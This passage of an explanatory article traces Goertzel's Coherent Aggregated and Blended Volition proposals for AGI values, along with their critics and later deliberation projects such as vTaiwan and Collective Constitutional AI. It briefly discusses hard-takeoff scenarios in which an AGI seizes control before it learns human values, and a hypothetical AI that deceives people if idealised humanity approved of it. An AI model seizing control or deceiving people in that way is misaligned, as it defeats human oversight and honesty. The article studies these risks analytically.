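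Other accounts confirm that the participants were influential. The South African site Thought Leader lists Tito Mboweni and Trevor Manuel, who both later became finance ministers, and reports that the team presented its work to members of the cabinet. The evidence that Mont Fleur had a large effect on the end of apartheid is weaker. Even Reos Partners say the negotiations began before the team invited Kahane. Dozens of other forums were meeting in the same period, and Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* lists Mont Fleur as one of several scenario projects, which date back to the early 1980s. An article in the Mail & Guardian, which had published the scenarios, credits the exercise with "some contribution" to the country's path. That seems fair, though nobody can separate its effect from that of other events at the time.

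It is also doubtful that Mont Fleur produced a blend of values. The participants agreed that four futures were plausible, but this did not require them to agree on what they wanted. Flight of the Flamingos comes closest to a blend, since it combines growth that reaches the poor with policies the country can afford. But the team meant its stories to stimulate debate, not to bind a government or an AGI.

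In *A New Way to Work with the Future*, a chapter of his later book, Kahane recalls that when the exercise ended he did not know whether the method would work elsewhere. Using it for all eight billion people in groups of 22 would require more than 360 million groups, and someone would then have to blend the results from all of them.

### From an algorithm to a human process

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, an optimisation algorithm searches for the best set of goals, whereas in CBV people produce the goals by talking to one another, with help from computers. Goertzel and Pitt presented the new name as a clarification, but CBV is a different proposal. They thought people working together would probably settle what humanity values better than an optimising machine would. They made this argument against CEV, but it applies equally to the CAV of 2010. It also fits their general distrust of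 "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone.

The change brought Goertzel closer to Yudkowsky in one respect. Goertzel and Pitt thought that a deep collective discussion might involve many of the same kinds of extrapolation as CEV. People who spend days with their opponents learn new facts, think for longer and grow up a little further together, and they do this in reality rather than in an AI's model. This addresses Goertzel's unease about having an AI do people's growing up for them. If Fred decides after such discussions that he should not marry Susie, he has reached that conclusion himself.

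Discussion is unlikely to take people as far as CEV might, though. If everyone alive shares a moral blind spot, discussion may never expose it. CBV also has no explicit counterpart to CAV's evidence criterion. A blend has to be compact, harmonious and acceptable to the people involved, so one that includes a false belief they all share could still qualify.

Goertzel and Pitt argued that CBV would be easier to carry out than CEV. CEV would require many subtle judgement calls about how to extrapolate, and they thought people could build online tools for deep discussion much sooner than software that could extrapolate humanity's wishes. This comparison understates the difficulty of CBV, because people would also have to use the tools and reach agreement. CBV also requires judgement calls about who takes part, who moderates and when a blend is good enough, but participants can see many of these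 choices and object to them, while few people could check the settings of an extrapolation algorithm.

Goertzel and Pitt also saw "no strong basis" for believing that people's extrapolated wishes would converge, or that the result would be comprehensible to humans if they did. They argued that equally intelligent people can disagree about ethics because they have had different experiences in a different order and learned different assumptions in childhood. This doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to CBV, since people may still disagree after talking at length. CBV does require less agreement, because two people can both accept the filters without coming to want the same things. However, Yudkowsky had planned for failure by having the AI wait or stop safely, while Goertzel and Pitt did not specify what an AGI should do if people never agreed on a blend.

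### Hard takeoff and the problem of consensus

Sotala and Yampolskiy considered CBV more likely than CEV to be computationally feasible. On one interpretation, CEV requires modeling how everyone on Earth would develop. In CBV, AGIs cooperate with people to find out what those people want, which means much of this work happens outside the computer.

But Sotala and Yampolskiy thought CBV would fail in a *hard takeoff*, in which an AGI becomes far more capable than people so quickly that they cannot respond. The AGI would take control before anyone had taught it the right values. Goertzel and Pitt had conceded much of this. They hoped a community of AGIs could restrain any member that went wrong, but admitted that this would not protect against one that suddenly became far more capable than the others. They wanted the discussion tools and AGI to develop together so that the blend would be ready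 in time. CBV therefore depends on another of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals, to keep early self-improvement slow and people closely involved.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also objected that any scheme requiring absolute consensus is unworkable in a large group, because anyone who stood to lose from a change could block it. Simple arithmetic supports this objection. If each person has an independent 99% chance of accepting a blend, a group of 22 will agree unanimously about 80% of the time, and a group of 1,000 about once in 23,000 attempts. People influence one another, so discussion could improve these odds, but probably not by enough for billions of people.

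It is less clear whether CBV requires absolute consensus. In their introduction, Goertzel and Pitt want a blend to be "broadly acceptable", and people need only agree "to some extent" that it includes enough of the essential elements of their views. Later they write that "everybody has to agree" that it has captured enough of the essence. The LessWrong wiki entry *Coherent Blended Volition* follows the stricter wording and describes the blend as a solution "with which no human would disagree". Even under that wording, losing out does not by itself give someone a veto, because people only have to find enough of their views in the result. B might have to help pay for the filters and still accept that the blend protects the jobs.

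In practice the difference may be small, since people who dislike the result can deny that it includes enough of their views. Suppose again that nine agents out of ten want to persecute the tenth. If everyone has to agree, the tenth can refuse, a protection that CAV did not offer. The nine can also refuse any blend that leaves the persecution out, so the outcome depends on what happens when there is no agreement. If the condition is relaxed so that 90% is enough, the nine can go ahead. Goertzel and Pitt set no threshold, so it is hard to tell how much protection a minority would have.

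### The 2014 chapter

Goertzel reused much of the 2012 paper in a two-volume book on how to build an AGI (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014). Pitt and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj co-authored the chapter, *The Engineering and Development of Ethics*. Like the 2012 paper, it has a note that refers readers to Yudkowsky's CEV paper so they can judge for themselves.

The contents list in Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller's 2013 draft of *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* gives an idea of what else they kept. The chapter has sections on linking AGI to the Global Brain, consensus between people with divergent views, soft takeoffs, and hard takeoffs. Its conclusion offers eight ways to bias AGI toward Friendliness instead of nine. None of the chapter's headings mention CAV or CBV.

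## Why few researchers took the idea up (2010 to 2026)

Few researchers apart from Goertzel and his co-authors have discussed CAV or CBV. CBV's best-known follower is Audrey Tang, a programmer and later Taiwan's first digital minister, who applied the idea to a dispute about taxis.

### Who cited CAV and CBV

LessWrong, an online forum where many people discussed Yudkowsky's ideas, has a wiki entry on each proposal. The entry on CAV summarises Goertzel's post, and most of its revisions correct the summary. The Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety researchers, carries the same entry and lists it as last updated in September 2020.

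Kaj Sotala, one of the entry's editors, also co-wrote the survey that compared CBV with CEV. The survey cites more than 300 works, and eleven are by Goertzel, including the 2010 post and the 2012 paper. But Sotala and Yampolskiy did not select CBV as one of the most promising approaches. For the long term, they chose value learning, in which an AI works out people's values from evidence, and AGIs with human-like minds.

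Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, starts from Goertzel and Pitt's aim of improving the odds of a Friendly AGI and asks what kind of ethics would help. He objects to theories in which a single judge applies a principle to get the answer. In a Harvard lecture, Michael Sandel asked whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to supply organs to four dying ones. A student suggested taking the organs from one of the four, who would die anyway, to save the other three. Sandel said this spoiled the example, but Cox thinks an AGI should learn to look for such options. Cox also replaces the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule" of treating others as they would have you treat them, which is best learned by asking them. He admits that an AGI trained to negotiate could still turn out unfriendly.

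Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) cites the 2012 paper too. No prototype of CAV has turned up, though he thought in 2010 that existing tools were good enough to build one.

### Too little to work with

Nobody seems to have explained in print why researchers passed CAV over, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely reason is that the proposal gave them little to build on. In the comments on *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel wrote that it was "just a blog post" and that the details would depend on the technology available when someone built it. He thought it might be possible to prove interesting theorems about CAV's benefits and limits, but he didn't state any. Anyone who wanted to extend the idea would first have had to choose a metric, a logic and a set of weights.

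In its simplest form, CAV also overlapped with existing work. In 2002 the logicians Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez published a framework for merging conflicting sets of beliefs into one consistent set. One of their methods picks the consistent set with the smallest total distance from the originals, which favours the majority. Others give more weight to whoever would lose most. The choice between these methods is the same one that decided whether the mill stayed open. A logician would therefore have found little new in Goertzel's post, and because he did not mention such research, a reader from AI would not have known where to look for theorems.

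The full version of CAV needed technology that did not exist, because Goertzel wanted to use brain scans to find out what people valued. OpenCog, which he hoped to use for prototypes, was also unfinished. In a 2023 paper, he and a large team presented a new version, OpenCog Hyperon, as a framework for human-level AGI. These obstacles explain why nobody has run CAV on humanity, but not why nobody has built a small prototype, which would need only an ordinary computer.

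Ed Porter suggested another obstacle at the time, writing that CEV and CAV would have little effect unless the people who build and deploy AGIs decided that such limits were in their own interest. He doubted that the elites of any country would hand such a powerful technology to the public. That may be why no company or government tried CAV, but it explains less well why few academics studied it, since they often study schemes that powerful people don't want to adopt.

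### The dispute with the Singularity Institute

The people most interested in what a superintelligence should want were mostly in or around the Singularity Institute, and Goertzel disagreed with them about how to make AGI safe. The first commenter on his post pointed out that Yudkowsky mainly wanted a *provably* Friendly AI, and that CAV was almost surely not that. Goertzel edited the post to acknowledge this, but added that CEV might not be provably Friendly either. He also wrote that CAV had not been formalised very far, but that nobody had formalised CEV or Friendliness even to that extent.

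Seven months later, in October 2010, he made the disagreement public in a post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He summarized the Scary Idea as the claim that pursuing advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. As he reconstructed the argument, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people, human values are complex and easy to get slightly but fatally wrong, and a hard takeoff would leave no time to correct mistakes. Goertzel replied that nobody builds an AGI by picking a mind at random. He agreed that AGI ethics was very important but doubted that theory alone would solve it. He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, study their behavior, and develop a theory from the results.

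The two sides kept talking. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) by saying that he and Goertzel both believed that involuntary death is bad and avoidable, that people can enhance themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity is on a risky course. He also said that they disagreed about much else.

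Goertzel and Pitt also wanted AGI development to be open source so that no small group could control the result, but if the Institute was right, publishing the code of a promising AGI would be reckless.

CAV offered no proof to people who wanted one, and people who wanted to build AGI first had no immediate use for a way to combine the values of billions. Hostility is a poor explanation for the neglect, because LessWrong's users wrote up both proposals, and Sotala worked for the Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, when he and Yampolskiy published their survey.

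### The debate about aggregation without CAV

Goertzel had offered CAV as a more practical version of CEV. That advantage mattered less once Arbital restated CEV as a goal only for a superintelligence that its makers already knew how to aim. Researchers who were still trying to make an AI reliably pursue any goal at all had little reason to choose between CAV and CEV, which were both long-term targets.

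Recent critics of CEV share some of Goertzel's doubts but draw on other ideas. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a precursor and does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist find that they share a single extrapolated volition. The paper rejects the idea of a hidden goal common to humanity and argues that people instead have the detailed morality of their own cultures.

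*Position* (2026) objects that CEV treats whatever idealised humanity would want as correct, so if idealised humanity approved of kindly lies, the AI would lie. It proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, with room for different values above it. The objection applies even more strongly to CAV, which has no such minimum. CAV's evidence criterion only favours well-supported beliefs, and nothing in CAV requires the AI to be honest if most people would rather be deceived.

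Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, gave the general problem a clearer form in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). His main examples are CEV and "bottom-up" ethics, in which a machine learns morality from the people around it. Baum argued that society has no single aggregate view waiting for an AI to discover. Designers must first make three decisions:

- *Standing*: whose views count.
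- *Measurement*: how to find out what those views are.
- *Aggregation*: how to combine them.

Baum thought that designers could not leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs them made before it can consult anyone. Most of Goertzel's free parameters concern aggregation, and he left measurement to future brain scanners. He hardly discussed standing, and did not say whether CAV's "population of intelligent agents" includes infants, people not yet born or other AIs. If C in the mill example were an AI that the mill's owner could copy a thousand times, whether to count C at all would matter much more than which average to use.

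### Goertzel's later work

Goertzel may never have had much faith in the kind of discussion that CBV required. In the 2010 comments he wrote that he saw little hope of making humanity much more intelligent collectively through education or the web, and that only technology that modifies the brain or connects to it directly would do so. Yet CBV, two years later, relied on online discussion. By May 2021 he was running the company SingularityNET, chairing three organisations and serving as chief scientist of several others (Goertzel 2021, *Goertzel CV May 2021*), which left him little time to develop an idea from an old blog post.

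His approach to AI values changed too. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016) proposes two theses. The first is that an AGI which learns human values through experience, as its intelligence grows towards the human level, will probably adopt them sincerely. The second is that if such an AGI keeps improving itself, it will end up with roughly the values people would have if they enhanced their own minds. He admitted that neither thesis was proven. Together they would make CAV largely unnecessary, because the AGI would learn its values from experience and nobody would have to calculate a summary of everyone's. The second thesis also brings him close to CEV, since he now expected the AGI's growth to stand in for humanity's, an idea that had made him uneasy in 2010.

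Goertzel returned more often to the question of how an AGI can keep its goals while it changes. In 2010, the same year as CAV, he sketched a design called GOLEM for this purpose. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes an informal argument that GOLEM would be "steadfast", meaning it would keep its initial goals while becoming far more intelligent. Goertzel also suggested there that the first powerful AGIs might take much of their ethical character from how people use narrower AI systems in practice.

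His 2024 paper on metagoals uses fixed-point theorems to study the same question. The simplest concerns a rule $T$ that turns each state $x$ of a system into its next state $T(x)$. Suppose that for some $k<1$,

$$d(T(x),T(y)) \le k\,d(x,y)$$

for any two states $x$ and $y$. Each revision then brings all possible versions of the system closer together, and under mild conditions repeated revision leads to a single stable state. In CAV, Goertzel had used distance to compare one person's goals with another's. The theorem can show that a system will settle down, but not that it will settle on anything people want.

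### Coherent Blended Volition in Taiwan

Tang came across CBV through LessWrong. In an interview (Kamiya and Tang, 2026), Tang compares CEV to sending a digital double to the gym, where the double gets strong while its owner loses muscle. Tang says CBV is more like an exoskeleton, which helps people but leaves them to do the exercise. Tang calls a consultation about Uber "my first implementation" of the idea.

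The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process that lets citizens help draft policy. The Computational Democracy Project dates vTaiwan's first test, on how to regulate Uber, to August 2015. Its main tool was Polis, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Participants can't reply to each other's statements, which keeps them from starting arguments. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that are popular in more than one group.

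Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* reproduces figures from Tang's account. Four groups soon merged into two. One wanted the city to cancel the registration of Uber's local company (75% support), and the other preferred Uber even when there were plenty of taxis (77%). Because Polis listed the most popular statements first, people began to write for a wider audience. In the final statements, 95% of participants across all groups agreed that the government should push taxi companies to improve until their service matched Uber's.

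That is a fair example of a blend, because it keeps the passengers' wish for better service and gives taxis a future. There is also good evidence that CBV influenced the process. Tang titled a 2016 article "Uber responds to vTaiwan's coherent blended volition" and wrote in *All of Audrey Tang's Comments + Replies* that vTaiwan was "already modeled after CBV in 2015". CBV did not influence the software, Polis. According to MIT Technology Review, Colin Megill and some friends in Seattle created it after the Occupy Wall Street and Arab Spring protests.

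In a published conversation, Tang and plex, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, discussed whether CBV could extend from questions about taxis to guiding superintelligence. plex argued that AIs that devote fewer resources to looking after humans will gradually outcompete those that devote more, and that blending by itself does nothing to stop this. People today might find the result horrifying. Tang replied that communities practiced at reaching agreement could also agree not to build the next, more dangerous system. plex agreed that this would be good but still thought that powerful AI would need a general theory of alignment first. Tang's answer works only if everyone who could build such a system joins the agreement.

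### Newer ways to collect and combine values

In March 2024 Taiwan faced a wave of fraudulent advertisements that used faked images of well-known people. Tang says in the interview with Kamiya that the government texted 200,000 random numbers, and thousands of people volunteered to discuss what to do. Organisers chose 447 of them by stratified random sampling, to keep the group representative of the population, and seated them at online tables of ten with AI assistance. A participant could put a measure forward only after convincing the other nine at the table that they could at least live with it. One proposal was to make platforms jointly liable for losses from unsigned advertisements. Tang reports that the main ideas won more than 85% support and became law within months, and that such scams then fell by more than 94%, according to ministry figures.

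The rule that people must be able to live with a proposal is close to CBV's condition that a blend include enough of everyone's views. The rule worked at tables of ten, where near-unanimity is realistic, but the whole assembly needed only a large majority. Nearly everyone also wanted to stop the fraud, which made this an easier test than a conflict over basic values. Tang now advises Engaged California, which has used similar methods to consult survivors of the Los Angeles fires, state employees and people whose jobs AI affects.

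Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI as a mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election chose one. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the AI revised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people overall, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This mediator avoids the circularity in CBV's plan for an AGI facilitator because members can read its statements and reject them. The predicted rankings are also a very modest form of extrapolation, and people can check them minutes later.

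In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public constitution did as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

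To find broad support, the project used a score that multiplies the rates of agreement in different groups:

$$C(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g(s)+1}{N_g(s)+2}$$

Here $N_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on statement $s$, and $A_g(s)$ is the number who agreed. Suppose 900 people want to persecute the other 100, and the software recognises the two sides as separate groups. The statement in favour of persecution scores only about 0.01, because the groups' approval rates are multiplied and the second group's is close to zero. In CAV, an ordinary average would favour the 900. The statement against persecution scores even lower, about 0.001, so neither statement counts as common ground, and the outcome again depends on what happens when people fail to agree. But if the software puts all 1,000 people in one group, the statement in favour of persecution scores 0.90.

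In a related exercise in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, which it chose itself.
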